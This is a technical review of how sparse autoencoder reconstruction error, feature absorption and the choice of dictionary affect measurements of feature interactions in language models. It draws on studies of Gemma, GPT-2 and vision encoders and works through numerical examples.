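Engels and colleagues tested whether the nonlinear error matters by inserting the reconstruction at layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B with either the linear or the nonlinear part of the error added back. Each part reduced the loss roughly in proportion to its size, with perhaps a little more from the linear part. So the nonlinear error also contains something useful, and we can't ignore the floor. The test covered only one layer of one model and measured only the average loss.

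The nonlinear part also seems slightly harder to describe with features. A second SAE trained on the nonlinear error left 59% of that error's variance unexplained, compared with 54% for one trained on the linear error. The features learned from the nonlinear error also scored about five percentage points lower in a test of whether a written description predicts when a feature is active.

Engels and colleagues tried two ways of shrinking the nonlinear error. They first kept the dictionary's directions but replaced the encoder with a slower search for the best feature strengths, using the same number of active features. This cut the total unexplained variance by 3% to 5% and left the nonlinear part almost unchanged. The result is slight evidence against the idea that the SAE's own mistakes are the main source of nonlinear error, because better strengths should remove some of those mistakes.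 But the mistakes could lie in the directions, or the search could produce mistakes like the encoder's.

SAE reconstructions of the earlier components that feed the residual stream at layer 20 worked better, predicting between 4% and 14% of the nonlinear error and between 6% and 10% of the total error. This is a modest gain for circuit analysis, because a researcher can trace part of an error node back to named features. The layer-20 reconstruction itself predicted half of the nonlinear error, but the two are bound to be related, because calculating the nonlinear error involves subtracting that reconstruction.

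### Are the errors worse than random noise?

An older dispute concerns how much harm an error of a given size does. In March 2024, Wes Gurnee reported that SAE errors in GPT-2 small were "pathological". He replaced each activation with either its reconstruction or a random point equally far from the original, and measured how much the model's next-token probabilities changed. In the residual stream, the reconstructions had about 2 to 4.5 times as much effect as the random points, depending on the layer. This was worrying because it suggested that SAEs make systematic mistakes where the model is most sensitive.

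Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, reproduced the result but thought the comparison was unfair because Gurnee's random points lay equally in all directions. Real activations vary much more in some directions than others, and the model is probably more sensitive to the directions it uses.

Suppose, as an idealised example, that only a tenth of the dimensions affect the output, but that these contain half of the variance in real activations. For small changes, the KL divergence grows roughly with the square of the change, so a perturbation's effect on the output depends on how much of its squared length falls in those dimensions.

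| Perturbation of a given length | Share in the dimensions that matter | Harm relative to uniform noise |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform random noise | 10% | 1 |
| SAE error | 40% | 4 |
| Difference between two real activations | 50% | 5 |

Whether the SAE error here looks pathological or normal depends on what it is compared with. It is four times as harmful as uniform noise, but slightly less harmful than the difference between two activations from unrelated texts.

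Lee and Heimersheim introduced two baselines like the one in the last row. The first moves the activation along the difference between two other real activations. If activations are sums of features, this difference is also a sum of features, some with negative strengths. The second moves the activation along the difference between two artificial activations generated with the same mean and covariance as real ones. The two baselines gave very similar results, so the covariance seems to be what matters.

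The SAE errors looked much less unusual against these baselines. At layer 6, they had nearly the same effect as the artificial differences. The match varied considerably at other layers, and Lee and Heimersheim did not explain why. Engels and colleagues later wrote that the effect disappears with a better baseline, which slightly overstates the results.

Engels and colleagues also credit this finding to an earlier post, *Interim research report* (Heimersheim and Mendel, 2024), but the post didn't test SAE errors. Heimersheim and Mendel argued that uniform noise is a poor baseline, and compared moving from an activation h towards another real activation h′ with moving towards an artificial one. Moving towards the real activation changed the output sooner. However, this means adding a multiple of h′ − h, which also removes part of h. Lee and Heimersheim found that directions containing this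 subtraction have an unusually large effect, and Heimersheim has since added a note to the post saying that he is less confident in its result.

The replies explain Gurnee's ratio, but they don't make the errors less harmful. Inserting a given reconstruction raises the loss by the same amount whichever baseline we compare it with. SAE errors do more damage than unstructured noise of the same length, and often about as much as an arbitrary mixture of features from other texts. The dispute dates from 2024 and concerns SAEs for a very small model, so the ratios shouldn't be applied to current dictionaries.

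### Activation plateaus

Uniform noise does so little harm partly because models are robust to small disturbances. Heimersheim and Mendel took real activations from an early layer of GPT-2 small and rotated them in random directions. In their example, the output barely changed until the angle reached about 40 degrees. They call this flat region around a real activation a plateau. When they started from artificial activations instead, the output began to change immediately.

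Their tentative explanation is that a network in superposition has to filter out interference. Suppose a perturbation of length 1 spreads evenly over 100 perpendicular feature directions, adding 0.1 to each. If later neurons ignore anything below 0.3, the perturbation has no effect. A perturbation of the same length along a single feature direction adds 1 to that feature, so later neurons respond to it. They would also respond to an SAE error that consists of a few missing features, even though the error is no larger than the noise.

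Lee and Heimersheim scaled SAE errors to various lengths to see where their plateaus ended. For ordinary SAEs, the damage stayed low at first and then rose steadily, much as it did for the artificial differences. They also tested end-to-end SAEs, which are trained to match the model's output, either instead of the activation or in addition to it. These SAEs leave long errors that do little harm, but the damage rose steeply once the perturbation passed a length of about 50 (two real activations at that layer are about 82 apart on average). The result of comparing SAE errors with other perturbations can therefore depend on the length chosen.

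*Activation plateaus*, a 2025 study of GPT-2 Large, traces the plateaus to the MLP layers. It took pairs of texts that differed only in their last token and moved gradually from one text's early activation to the other's. For some pairs, the output stayed close to that of the first text and then switched abruptly to that of the second. The switch became sharper with each layer. Holding the MLP outputs fixed removed the plateaus completely, while holding the attention outputs fixed had little effect. The plateaus remained in a version of the model without layer normalisation. *Characterizing stable regions* (2024) reports that the regions of stable output appear much larger than the regions within which a network's MLP neurons all stay in one linear regime.

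Plateaus are another reason why the effects of large changes may not add up as those of small changes do, since a change that crosses the edge of a plateau can have a sudden effect. Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues built artificial activations out of SAE features, matching some of the statistics and geometry of the features in real activations, but these still lacked the plateaus found around real activations. The plateaus could depend on the reconstruction error, or on how features occur together.

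### The size and placement of the error

A low reported error can be misleading when one direction dominates the activations. If a single direction contains 99.9% of the variance, a dictionary that reconstructs it perfectly but misses a third of everything else leaves only 0.03% of the total variance unexplained. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* found nearly this in Qwen-2.5-7B, where SAEs explained 99.96% of the total variance but left 33% of the variance outside the dominant direction unexplained. Across the models tested, the unexplained share outside that direction ranged from 12% to 33%. Google's Gemma Scope 2 dictionaries are less affected, with an unexplained share outside the direction about 2.1 times the overall share.

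Part of this error is avoidable. The same study subtracted the dominant direction before training the SAE and added it back to the reconstruction afterwards. This reduced the remaining error by 33.9% in Qwen, but by only 0.8% to 4.9% in the other models tested. Most of the error outside the dominant direction must therefore have other causes.

Where the error falls can matter more than its size. *ReSAE* (2026) subtracts a linearly predictable component from the activations before training. Its dictionaries explain less variance than ordinary ones but recover more of the loss when reconstructions replace the activations at several layers at once. *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training* (2025) trains a finished SAE a little further to reduce the KL divergence, which substantially reduces the damage to the model's output. Shi and colleagues describe an SAE that used 593 features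 for the direction of highest variance, while an end-to-end SAE used two. Varying the activation along this direction had no effect on the model after the first token.

A dictionary may improve the model's predictions by omitting part of the activations. *ScopeSAE* (2026) reports reconstructions that give a lower loss than the original activations. It splits the error into a part aligned with the directions that locally affect the prediction and a part perpendicular to them. Adding back the aligned part lowered the loss by 0.11, while adding back the perpendicular part raised it by 0.33. A perturbation with no local effect should do little if the network is nearly linear over that distance, so the increase suggests that the error is large enough for curvature to matter. This result comes from one method's own SAE and may not apply to other dictionaries.

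A large reconstruction error doesn't necessarily make the features' effects less additive. Ma and colleagues compared six SAEs at the same layer of Gemma-3 1B on three behaviours, and measured how often an additive model wrongly predicted whether removing some features would raise or lower the readout. These mistakes were almost unrelated to the fraction of variance unexplained, with rank correlations between −0.11 and −0.01. They were more strongly correlated with the additivity residual, at 0.27 to 0.43.

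The second set of correlations arises partly by construction, since the residual and the mistakes come from the same additive model. The first set is more informative, but the experiment's design helps explain it. Ma and colleagues leave the reconstruction error in the activation whichever features they remove, so the error's effect on the readout varies only if the features interact with it.

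## Telling an interaction apart from reconstruction error

Suppose a neuron outputs ReLU(a + b + c − 1), where a, b and c are the contributions of three true features to its input. On one prompt, a and b are both 0.8 and c is 1. The dictionary has features for a and b but not c, so c is part of the reconstruction error. To test whether a and b interact, a researcher can start the four runs from the original activation, which contains the error, or from the reconstruction, which doesn't.

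| Starting point | Neither | a only | b only | Both | Second difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original activation (error kept) | 0 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 1.6 | 0 |
| Reconstruction (error dropped) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

The error term c cancels the threshold, so the effects of a and b add exactly when the error is included, but a and b have an effect only together when it is removed. Both rows describe the neuron correctly, but someone who saw only the second would report an interaction that doesn't occur on this prompt. They could also miss an interaction that does occur. If the neuron were ReLU(a + b + c) and c were −1, the effects would interact with the error included and add without it.

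Ma and colleagues and Guo and colleagues subtract feature contributions from the original activation. The ablations in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* start from the reconstruction, so any failure of additivity there occurs in a network that already lacks whatever the dictionary doesn't reconstruct. Hoang and colleagues measure the effects of single features starting from the reconstruction, but add the original error back when they ablate sets of features together. These joint ablations lower accuracy in all 12 combinations of task and SAE type, but we can't compare them directly with the single-feature effects because the baselines differ.

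### When the error contains half of the interaction

Now suppose c is absent, which leaves the threshold neuron ReLU(a + b − 1), and the dictionary has a but lacks b. On prompts where a and b are both 0.8, removing a lowers the output from 0.6 to 0. On prompts without b, the output is 0 with or without a. A test for interactions within a prompt finds nothing, because the dictionary has no second feature to pair with a. The interaction appears only as variation in the effect of removing a, which is 0.6 on some prompts and 0 on others.

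The gap between those two effects equals the second difference of a and b. But a researcher who doesn't know about b can't switch it on and off, and sees only that the effect of a varies. That variation could also come from changes in the strength of a, from words at other positions or from features that the dictionary does contain. Averaging over prompts hides the variation. If b is present on half the prompts that contain a, removing a lowers the output by 0.3 on average, but not by 0.3 on any single prompt.

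Guo and colleagues' analysis shows how such variation enters an average. To first order, the average effect of an ablation is the average edit times the average slope of the readout, plus a covariance:

average of (edit − average edit) · (slope − average slope).

For example, suppose the readout is a × b. On half the prompts a and b are both 0.8, and on the rest a is 0.4 and b is 0. The edit that removes a changes it by −0.6 on average, and the readout's average slope with respect to a is 0.4, so the product of the averages is −0.24. The true average effect of removing a is −0.32. The remaining −0.08 is the covariance between the edit and the slope, which is nonzero because a is stronger on the prompts where b makes the readout sensitive to it. Steering with a fixed vector has no covariance term because the edit is the same on every prompt. We can't conclude from a large covariance that b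 exists, because anything that makes the slope vary with the strength of a would produce one.

A missing feature causes a different mistake when researchers estimate effects from correlations. If b drives the answer and a merely tends to occur with it, a regression of the readout on the strength of a attributes some of b's effect to a. Guo and colleagues' analysis has a separate term for this error, called omitted-variable bias. In their tests, regressions predicted the right sign for only 17% to 35% of single-feature ablations that had any effect, compared with 91% to 97% for gradients. They identify other reasons for the regressions' failure, so these figures don't measure how much missing features matter. Ablating a avoids omitted-variable bias because it leaves b in place.

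### Holding the error fixed

Ma and colleagues keep the reconstruction error and every untested feature in a fixed background, h⁰, and switch only the tested features. They decided against building the activation from the kept features alone because keeping all the tested features would then no longer reproduce the model's own activation, and because the discarded part can affect behaviour. Fixing h⁰ also lets comparisons between dictionaries start from the same activation. They report no runs with the alternative, so their results don't show how much the choice changes the residuals.

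For the neuron at the start of this section, their design correctly finds that a and b are additive on the given prompt, where c is present. It doesn't show whether they would be additive without c. The tested activations also cover only a small region, with at most one dimension per tested feature. The rest of the network could be strongly nonlinear in every other direction and still give a residual of zero.

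Interactions between a tested feature and anything in h⁰ can't appear as pair terms, because h⁰ never changes. The untested features are held fixed just as the error is, so testing more of them gives some idea of how large the missed interactions might be. When Ma and colleagues raised the number of tested features from 6 to 20, the residual for greater-than comparisons nearly doubled. The original six were still in the set, so the rise came from adding features that had been part of h⁰. Nobody can do the same with the error, because it has no named parts to move out of h⁰.

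The error may also contain part of the features under test. SAE reconstructions tend to be shorter vectors than the original activations, by about 10% in Google's SAEs for Gemma 2, so subtracting a contribution could leave some of the feature behind. If a dictionary captured only half the strength of each feature in the threshold neuron, the second difference would be 0.2 instead of 0.6, the same as when a researcher deliberately halves the contributions. The features would look more additive only because the ablations were incomplete. A 10% shortfall would not change the second difference in this neuron, because removing 90% of either feature still takes the input below the threshold.

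### Measuring with and without the error

Running the same ablations starting from both the activation and the reconstruction shows whether the error matters. For two features a and b, the gap between the two second differences is the third difference of a, b and the error. In the opening example, this gap is 0 − 0.6 = −0.6. If the gap were zero, the error would not affect how those two features combine on that prompt.

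A researcher could extend this to larger sets by treating the error as one more item to keep or remove, much as Marks and colleagues treat it as a node in a circuit. In the opening example, this produces eight outputs and an additivity residual of 14%. About 2 points come from the average interaction of a and b, and the other 12 come from terms that include the error. The residual is 0% if the error is always kept and 33% if it is always removed. Varying the error shows that most of the interaction involves content outside the dictionary, which neither fixed setting can show.

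Even so, the error might contain a dense component or mistakes by the encoder rather than a missing feature. Removing the whole error at once may also put the model in a state it never normally reaches, where features interact in unusual ways. A less disruptive test would replace the error with one from an unrelated prompt. If the interaction between a and b stayed the same under many such replacements, a missing feature would be unlikely to explain it.

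### Controls with a known answer

When Ma and colleagues made the readout a fixed linear function of the activation, their method reported practically no interaction. This affine control (affine means linear plus a constant) shows that sampling and fitting don't create interactions by themselves. It can't test for the effects of a missing feature, because such a readout has the form

g(S) = k + v·h⁰ + Σᵢ∈S v·dᵢ.

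The error is inside h⁰, so it adds the same constant for every subset. The residual is zero whatever the dictionary has missed.

The artificial readouts with planted interactions have a similar limit, because all the planted interactions were among the items being switched and nothing was hidden in the background. In one readout with three-way interactions, the additive model missed 18% of the variance and the pairwise model missed 6.6%, so the method responds to interactions beyond pairs.

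A more relevant control would be to hide a feature on purpose. A researcher could measure the interactions among 16 features, then leave one of them permanently in h⁰ and remeasure the interactions among the other 15. The first set of runs predicts the results of the second, and repeating this for different hidden features would show how much omitting one feature can change the measured interactions among the rest. This would give a rough estimate of how much features missing from the dictionary distort the measurements, although those features may differ from the ones in the dictionary.

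### Comparing several dictionaries at one site

If a missing feature explains an interaction, a dictionary that includes the feature should give a different result, though the change need not be steady. Suppose a series of dictionaries recovers more and more of c from the opening example, and a researcher measures a and b from each reconstruction, leaving the recovered part of c in place.

| Share of c recovered | 0% | 20% | 50% | 80% | 100% |
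|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second difference of a and b | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0 |

From 0% to 20%, the reconstruction improves and the apparent interaction gets stronger, because the neuron is now at its threshold. Comparing only those two dictionaries would suggest that the interaction is unrelated to what the reconstruction leaves out. A wider SAE may also split or absorb some of the old features, which can make it hard to follow the same pair across dictionaries.

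A narrower question is whether additive predictions go wrong on the same prompts that the dictionary reconstructs badly. Ma and colleagues' comparison of six SAEs at layer 17 of Gemma-3 1B answers it. They measured failure by sign error, which counts predicted changes in the wrong direction, and by selection regret, the shortfall from choosing the subset with the highest predicted readout. The table gives the rank correlations of both measures with FVU (the unexplained fraction of the variance) and with the additivity residual, across 1,800 prompt-SAE pairs for each behaviour.

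| Measures compared | Copying | Agreement | Indirect object |
|---|---|---|---|
| FVU and sign error | −0.08 | −0.11 | −0.01 |
| FVU and selection regret | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.03 |
| Additivity residual and sign error | 0.27 | 0.43 | 0.40 |
| Additivity residual and selection regret | 0.22 | 0.24 | 0.20 |

FVU takes much less compute than the additivity residual, but the two do not vary together, so FVU cannot replace the residual as a warning that an additive explanation will fail. The correlations between the residual and the mistakes are modest, and measuring both on the same test subsets probably inflates them a little. Measuring each on a separate half of the subsets would remove this source of inflation.

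The comparison distinguishes interaction from reconstruction error, but it doesn't show whether an interaction depends on missing features. With the error held fixed, missing features can matter only by changing the effects of the tested features, which can create or remove an interaction. In the opening example, c removes an interaction, while in ReLU(a + b + c) with c at −1, it creates one. If both cases are common, the correlation with FVU could be near zero even though missing features strongly affect which pairs interact.

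FVU also measures the size of the error, not whether the error lies in a direction that the tested computation uses. A dictionary that reconstructs a prompt badly may have smaller contributions to remove. This would make the effects look more additive and could offset any loss of additivity from the larger error. Ma and colleagues don't give the widths or sparsities of the six SAEs, so we can't tell from their results how the residual changes with either.

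It would be more informative to measure the same pair of features in increasingly accurate dictionaries, both with and without the reconstruction error. The two results must converge as the error shrinks. Once they had, any remaining interaction couldn't be due to missing content. Current SAEs may never get that far, because their error seems to level off as they get wider. At layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, Engels and colleagues found that the fitted floor for this error is higher than their estimate of the nonlinear error alone. If both trends continue, even extremely wide SAEs will leave some error that a linear function of the activation can predict.

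### Synthetic models

When researchers generate the activations themselves, they know the true features and can work out exactly what a dictionary has missed. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) generates activations as weighted sums of 16,384 directions in 768 dimensions, with about 34 active at a time. Many features can be active only when a broader one is, as "golden retriever" implies "dog". The recommended SAE has 4,096 features, too few to have one for each true feature.

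None of the SAE designs they tested was perfect on this benchmark, and good reconstruction did not guarantee good features. Matching Pursuit SAEs, which choose their active features one after another, reduced the error by exploiting chance overlaps between the true directions, without learning the directions themselves. So if a dictionary has no feature for c, c does not necessarily end up in the error. The dictionary can reconstruct c fairly well as a mixture of other features, in which case the error is small but ablating the feature labelled "a" also removes some of c.

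Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, found a similar conflict in a toy network that represents 22 features in eight dimensions. An SAE with 13 active features per input had a reconstruction loss of about 0.0003 but recovered only 11% of the true directions. With four active features, the SAE's loss was 34 times higher, but it recovered all the true directions. Choosing the dictionary with the lowest error would have given nearly the worst units for measuring interactions.

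Bal's network also has a nonlinear output stage, so the effects of ablations can be measured. In a poorly trained SAE, 17 of the 22 true features had a matching learned feature that was never active when the true feature was present, compared with two in a well-trained SAE. A dictionary can therefore contain a feature's direction while the feature's strength goes into the error or into other learned features. Part of the result comes from ignoring signs when matching directions. If two true features point in opposite directions, one learned feature counts as a match for both, although it can be active for only one. A small test on a published SAE for GPT-2 Small found that one of seven matches was inactive, but seven matches are too few to estimate a rate.

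SynthSAEBench generates activations but has no readout, so it has no interactions to measure. Adding a readout would be straightforward. Chanin already uses the benchmark to check whether common SAE scores agree with the true quality of the features, and researchers could check interaction measures the same way. They would choose which true features interact, train SAEs that miss some of those features, and see whether keeping, dropping or switching the error comes closest to the known interaction values. The result would depend on the chosen readout, but a measure that failed this test would be hard to trust in a language model.

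### Can the size of the errors reveal the cause?

Under one proposed rule for crosscoders, large reconstruction errors at every compute budget would be evidence against the linear representation hypothesis, while small errors with only loose provable bounds would suggest that features interact. A linear dictionary should reconstruct activations poorly if they aren't sparse sums, and a proof that handles features one at a time should give loose bounds if the features interact. Both inferences therefore have some logic behind them, but both have counterexamples.

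SAEs can make large errors even on synthetic data that is exactly linear. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* describes a test with 3,200 true features in 100 dimensions, using SAEs with the right number of features and the right sparsity. Three SAE designs explained only 67% to 73% of the variance and recovered almost none of the true features, while a fourth recovered nearly all of them in one setting. The test was demanding, because 20 of the 3,200 features were active at a time, and the storage formula of Garg and colleagues says this needs on the order of 20 × log(160), or about 100, dimensions. But the errors still can't be evidence against linearity, since the data was linear by construction.

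Other results also suggest that the training method is at fault. The theory in *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) implies that SAEs generally fail to recover all the true features unless those features are extremely sparse, and experiments on synthetic data supported this. In a review of such tests, Shi and colleagues cite recovery rates of 7% to 43% for dictionaries that matched the data in width and sparsity. They warn against comparing rates between studies because the studies generate data and match features differently.

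The persistent error that Engels and colleagues found in real models resembles the evidence against linearity that the rule describes, but they also report a result that favours linearity. They could predict the squared length of the whole activation almost perfectly with a linear function of the activation, as they would expect if the activation were a sum of nearly perpendicular features. They call this reassuring for the linear representation hypothesis, though the test is indirect, because a few directions with very large variance could account for most of the length. A dense component could also explain the persistent error, which would count against sparsity without implying that the model represents anything nonlinearly.

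A small reconstruction error isn't good evidence for separate linear features. Engels and colleagues cite earlier work that found circular representations in Mistral and Llama models, where the position around a circle carries the information. Sixteen evenly spaced directions, with only one active at a time, can reconstruct points on a circle and leave only 1.3% of the variance unexplained. The dictionary would then have 16 features for what the model may treat as a single angle.

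A bound can be loose because of the proof as well as the network. *Interactions between crosscoder features* replaces ReLU(x) with |x| in its proof, a step the researchers describe as crude. The bound allows for an error even at neurons where the features' effects add exactly, and this allowance can grow from layer to layer.

The penalty experiment in the same paper shows that the bound also depends on the choice of features. With the language model unchanged, the penalty doubled the dominant feature's share of a neuron's input and added almost no reconstruction loss, which left a smaller remainder to bound. The original features may really have interacted more, since interaction is always relative to a set of features, and the fall in Shapley–Taylor pair scores supports this. In that case, a loose bound is evidence about only one dictionary, and another dictionary with nearly the same error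 might have a tighter bound.

The second half of the rule also requires the errors to be small, but in the last layer of these crosscoders the reconstruction lost most of what the MLP contributes. When the errors are that large and the bounds are also loose, the rule can't show which problem is responsible.

In some cases, "missing feature" and "interaction" are two descriptions of the same thing. Suppose an activation contains an extra vector v whenever features 1 and 2 are both active. An ordinary dictionary without v leaves it in the error, and a wider one might learn it as a new feature. *PolySAE* (2026) instead adds products of two or three feature strengths to the decoder. With two features, a decoder of this kind could be

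ĥ = w₀ + z₁w₁ + z₂w₂ + z₁z₂v,

where w₀ is a constant offset. The wider dictionary and the product term can give identical reconstructions, so no measure of error can choose between them. In one example from *PolySAE*, an interaction combines a feature for secrets with one for Snowden and WikiLeaks in a text about a documentary called "WikiSecrets". An ordinary SAE could learn a separate feature for that combination. The strengths of the learned interactions had a correlation of only 0.06 with how often the features occurred together, so they weren't simply a record of co-occurrence.

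To test which description is more useful for predicting the model's behaviour, a researcher could add v to activations where neither of the two original features is active. If later layers respond as they do when v occurs naturally, v works as a feature in its own right. If v has its usual effect only when the other two are active, adding it to the dictionary would leave an interaction unexplained.

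## How the choice of dictionary changes the interactions found

In the threshold neuron from earlier, ReLU(a + b − 1), two features that each contribute 0.8 have a second difference of 0.6. A different dictionary can remove this interaction without changing the network or the activation. If the dictionary has a single feature for the combination, that feature contributes 1.6 and replaces the other two. Removing it lowers the output from 0.6 to 0, but there is no other active feature for it to interact with.

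SAE training favours the combined feature if the combination occurs often enough to justify a dictionary entry. For example, if the two contributions are perpendicular and each has length 0.8, the sparsity penalty is 1.6λ for separate features but 1.13λ for one feature that points along their sum. The reconstruction is the same in both cases.

The combined feature hides the conjunction in two places. The SAE's encoder now has to detect when both parts are present, a step that the list of features doesn't show. The neuron also still has its threshold, so halving the combined contribution lowers the input to 0.8 and the output to zero. An on/off test misses this effect of the threshold, just as it misses curvature along single features when researchers compare a dictionary with rotations of itself.

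A dictionary can also create an interaction. Suppose one true feature contributes 1.6 to the neuron, and an SAE splits it into two features that share a direction, are active together and contribute 0.8 each. Their second difference is 0.6, although the network uses only one variable.

### Splitting and absorption

In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) studied how SAEs divide up features, using a task in which a language model names the first letter of a word. In one SAE for Gemma-2-2B, "starts with L" had split into two features, one for capital L and one for lower-case l. Splits like this are fairly harmless because a word starts with one or the other, so the two features are rarely active on the same token and have little chance to interact.

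Absorption causes more trouble. It happens when one feature implies another, as "short" implies "starts with S". An ideal dictionary would activate both features on the word "short". But an SAE can activate one fewer feature by adding the "starts with S" direction to the "short" feature and leaving the "starts with S" feature off for that word. The reconstruction is still perfect, and the sparsity penalty is lower for the reason given above.

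Chanin and colleagues reproduced this with four true features in 50 dimensions. The first was on for 25% of inputs and each of the others for 5%. When all four were independent, the SAE recovered them perfectly. When the second could be on only if the first was, the SAE learned a feature for the first that switched off whenever the second was on. Its direction for the second was the sum of the two true directions.

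They found the same pattern in Gemma-2-2B. One feature at layer 3 was active on most words that start with S, but not on "short", where a feature for that word was active instead. To test whether the "short" feature carried the first letter, they compared its direction with that of a linear probe trained to recognise words starting with S. The "short" feature matched the probe only about a fifth as well as the "starts with S" feature did, but it was about five times as strong on "short" as the other feature usually was, so it added a similar amount of the probe's direction. Ablating the "short" feature had by far the largest effect on the model's answer, but the effect was no longer significant when they first removed the part of the feature's direction that lay along the probe.

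Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds of published ones, and it was more common in wider and sparser SAEs. Wider SAEs reconstruct activations better, so the dictionaries with the smallest errors may also have the most gaps in their general features. The measured rates are probably too low, because they count only cases in which the general feature is completely off and one specific feature has a much larger effect than any other. The measurements also stop at layer 17, because attention has by then moved information about the letter to the end of the prompt, and ablations at the word itself have little effect.

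The experiments didn't measure interactions, but we can work out the consequences. Suppose a later layer multiplies "starts with S" by a request for a first letter. In an ideal dictionary, the two features interact on every word that starts with S. With absorption, the request interacts with "starts with S" on "sun" but with the "short" feature on "short". A researcher who averages over words would find one fairly strong interaction and many weak ones with features for particular words, even though the network has a single rule.

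Partial absorption can create an interaction between two dictionary features when a neuron depends on only one true feature. Suppose the true "starts with S" feature has strength 1, and the dictionary represents 0.4 of this with its "starts with S" feature and 0.6 with its "short" feature. A neuron that computes ReLU(strength − 0.5) outputs 0 for the first part alone, 0.1 for the second alone, and 0.5 for both together, which is more than the sum of the separate outputs.

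| Learned features present | Strength of the true feature | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 |
| "Starts with S" only | 0.4 | 0 |
| "Short" only | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| Both | 1 | 0.5 |

The neuron depends only on the word's first letter, but the second difference is 0.4, so the model appears to combine the word with that letter.

### Dictionaries trained from different seeds

An interaction between two learned features is easier to believe if it doesn't depend on the random seed used to train the SAE. A first requirement is that the effects of single features carry over from one seed to another. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* tests this on DINOv2 and SigLIP, two models that turn images into vectors. For each of three settings, the study trained five SAEs on the same layer from different seeds. It sampled 128 features from each SAE and matched them one to one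 with features in each of the other four, choosing the matching whose directions agreed best overall.

The test compares what happens when a feature and its match are ablated separately. If δ is the first ablation's effect on the encoder's output and δ′ the second's, the output error is

Σ‖δ′ − δ‖² ÷ Σ‖δ‖²,

summed over 500 held-out images. A pair passes if this is at most 0.25, so the two effects may differ by up to half the size of the first. A match whose effect has the right direction but only half the size just passes.

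The study also tried replacing the match with several features from the second SAE. One method chose up to eight features and removed them together. The other used ridge regression to fit a weighted sum of every feature in the second SAE to the first feature's contribution. The table gives the share of pairs that passed with each method.

| Setting | Active features per token | Single match | Up to eight features | Weighted sum of all features |
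|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, layer 6 | 552 | 12% | 12% | 13% |
| SigLIP, layer 11 | 223 | 41% | 41% | 43% |
| DINOv2, layer 11, half as many features | 76 | 70% | 70% | 72% |

Some ablations carry over from one SAE to another. This is very unlikely to be chance, because no pair passed when the second SAE had random decoder directions or when the study shuffled the matches. But only 58% of the sampled features passed in all four other SAEs in the best setting, and only 8% in the worst. The three settings differ in several ways at once, so we can't say whether depth, sparsity or the encoder matters most. The SAEs at layer 6 were also not very sparse, with 552 active features per token.

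Simple splitting does not explain most of the failures. If the second SAE had only divided each feature into pieces, removing all the pieces should have reproduced the original effect, and the replacements would have passed far more often than the single matches. Absorption could explain why they didn't. Suppose the first SAE's "starts with S" feature doesn't activate on "short", and the second SAE's doesn't activate on "sun". The replacement then has to include the second SAE's "sun" feature to cover "sun", and removing that feature also removes everything else it represents. This is only a conjecture, and the study's SAEs represent images, not words.

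Most of the disagreement is already present at the edited layer. The study measures it there with

1 + r² − 2rcρ,

where c is the cosine between the two features' directions, ρ is the cosine between their strengths across tokens, and r is the ratio of their overall strengths. With equal overall strengths, a pair with c = 0.95 and ρ = 0.90 scores 0.29 and would fail at the same limit of 0.25, although both similarities look high. This score, which doesn't require running the later layers, predicted the outcome of the output test correctly for about 99% of pairs. Later layers can still make a difference. One pair that scored 0.18 at the edited layer had an output error of 0.45, and the disagreement persisted on new images.

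An interaction can carry over only if both of its features do. If features passed independently, both members of a pair would pass 49% of the time in the best setting and 1.4% in the worst. Even when both pass, the interaction may not carry over, because the test allows an error of up to half the size of a feature's effect, and an interaction can easily be smaller than that. A direct test would measure the second difference for the same pair in each SAE, preferably in a language model.

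### Choosing features by discovery scores

A dictionary may have tens of thousands of features, and the interactions a researcher finds depend on which ones they test. Researchers commonly rank features by a discovery score, which measures how closely a feature's strength follows the behaviour across ordinary prompts. The score might be a correlation, a regression coefficient or the result of a statistical test.

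Guo and colleagues prove that discovery scores of this kind generally can't determine the effect of editing the feature. Suppose the observed activations never vary in some direction u. We can then add a term to the readout that depends only on the position along u and is zero on every observed activation. All the discovery scores stay the same, but pushing an activation along u can now have an effect of any size, with either sign.

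How much this matters depends on the data. In the experiments, each group of comparable prompts in the evaluation data had at most 11 members, so the activations within each group varied in at most ten directions. Nearly all of a typical steering edit lay outside those directions. A much larger sample would vary in more directions and leave less undetermined, although a regression could still give the wrong answer for other reasons.

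For features selected by a statistical importance score, the effect estimated from the model's gradient was typically 3% to 5% of the effect implied by a regression. Among the selected candidates, the gradient ranked the feature with the largest measured steering effect first in 16 of 28 cases, compared with three for the importance score and one for the regression coefficient.

Splitting and absorption can contribute to these mistakes through the omitted-variable bias described earlier, because they spread one concept over several features whose strengths rise and fall together. In an example from Guo and colleagues, two coordinates always have the same value, but the readout uses only the second, so a regression assigns the first an effect that it doesn't have. If a researcher tested the first coordinate for interactions with other features, every second difference would be zero, even if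 the readout contained strong interactions involving the second coordinate.

Selecting features by their gradients avoids this problem, but it would discard redundant pairs like the one in the capped neuron, where both gradients are zero.

### Dictionaries that contain products

With many features, the decoder of *PolySAE*, which adds products of feature strengths to the usual sum, is

ĥ = c + Σᵢ zᵢwᵢ + λ₂ Σᵢⱼ zᵢzⱼbᵢⱼ + λ₃ Σᵢⱼₖ zᵢzⱼzₖtᵢⱼₖ.

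Here bᵢⱼ is the vector for a pair of features, tᵢⱼₖ is the vector for a triple, and λ₂ and λ₃ are learned during training. In one of the paper's examples, features for "star" and "coffee" are both active on "Starbucks". Without products, the sum of their contributions must lie in the plane that contains both features' directions. The pair's vector can point out of this plane, towards a direction for the brand.

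The SAEs had 16,384 features, which makes about 134 million pairs, far too many to learn a separate vector for each. *PolySAE* therefore gives every feature i a short list of numbers uᵢ, typically 64 of them, and calculates

bᵢⱼ = C(uᵢ ∗ uⱼ),

where ∗ multiplies two lists entry by entry and C is a matrix shared by all pairs. The triples work in the same way. In GPT-2 Small, this adds only about 3% to the number of parameters. The sums also include the terms with i = j, which contain zᵢ². Some of what the extra terms learn may therefore be curvature in single features, not interactions.

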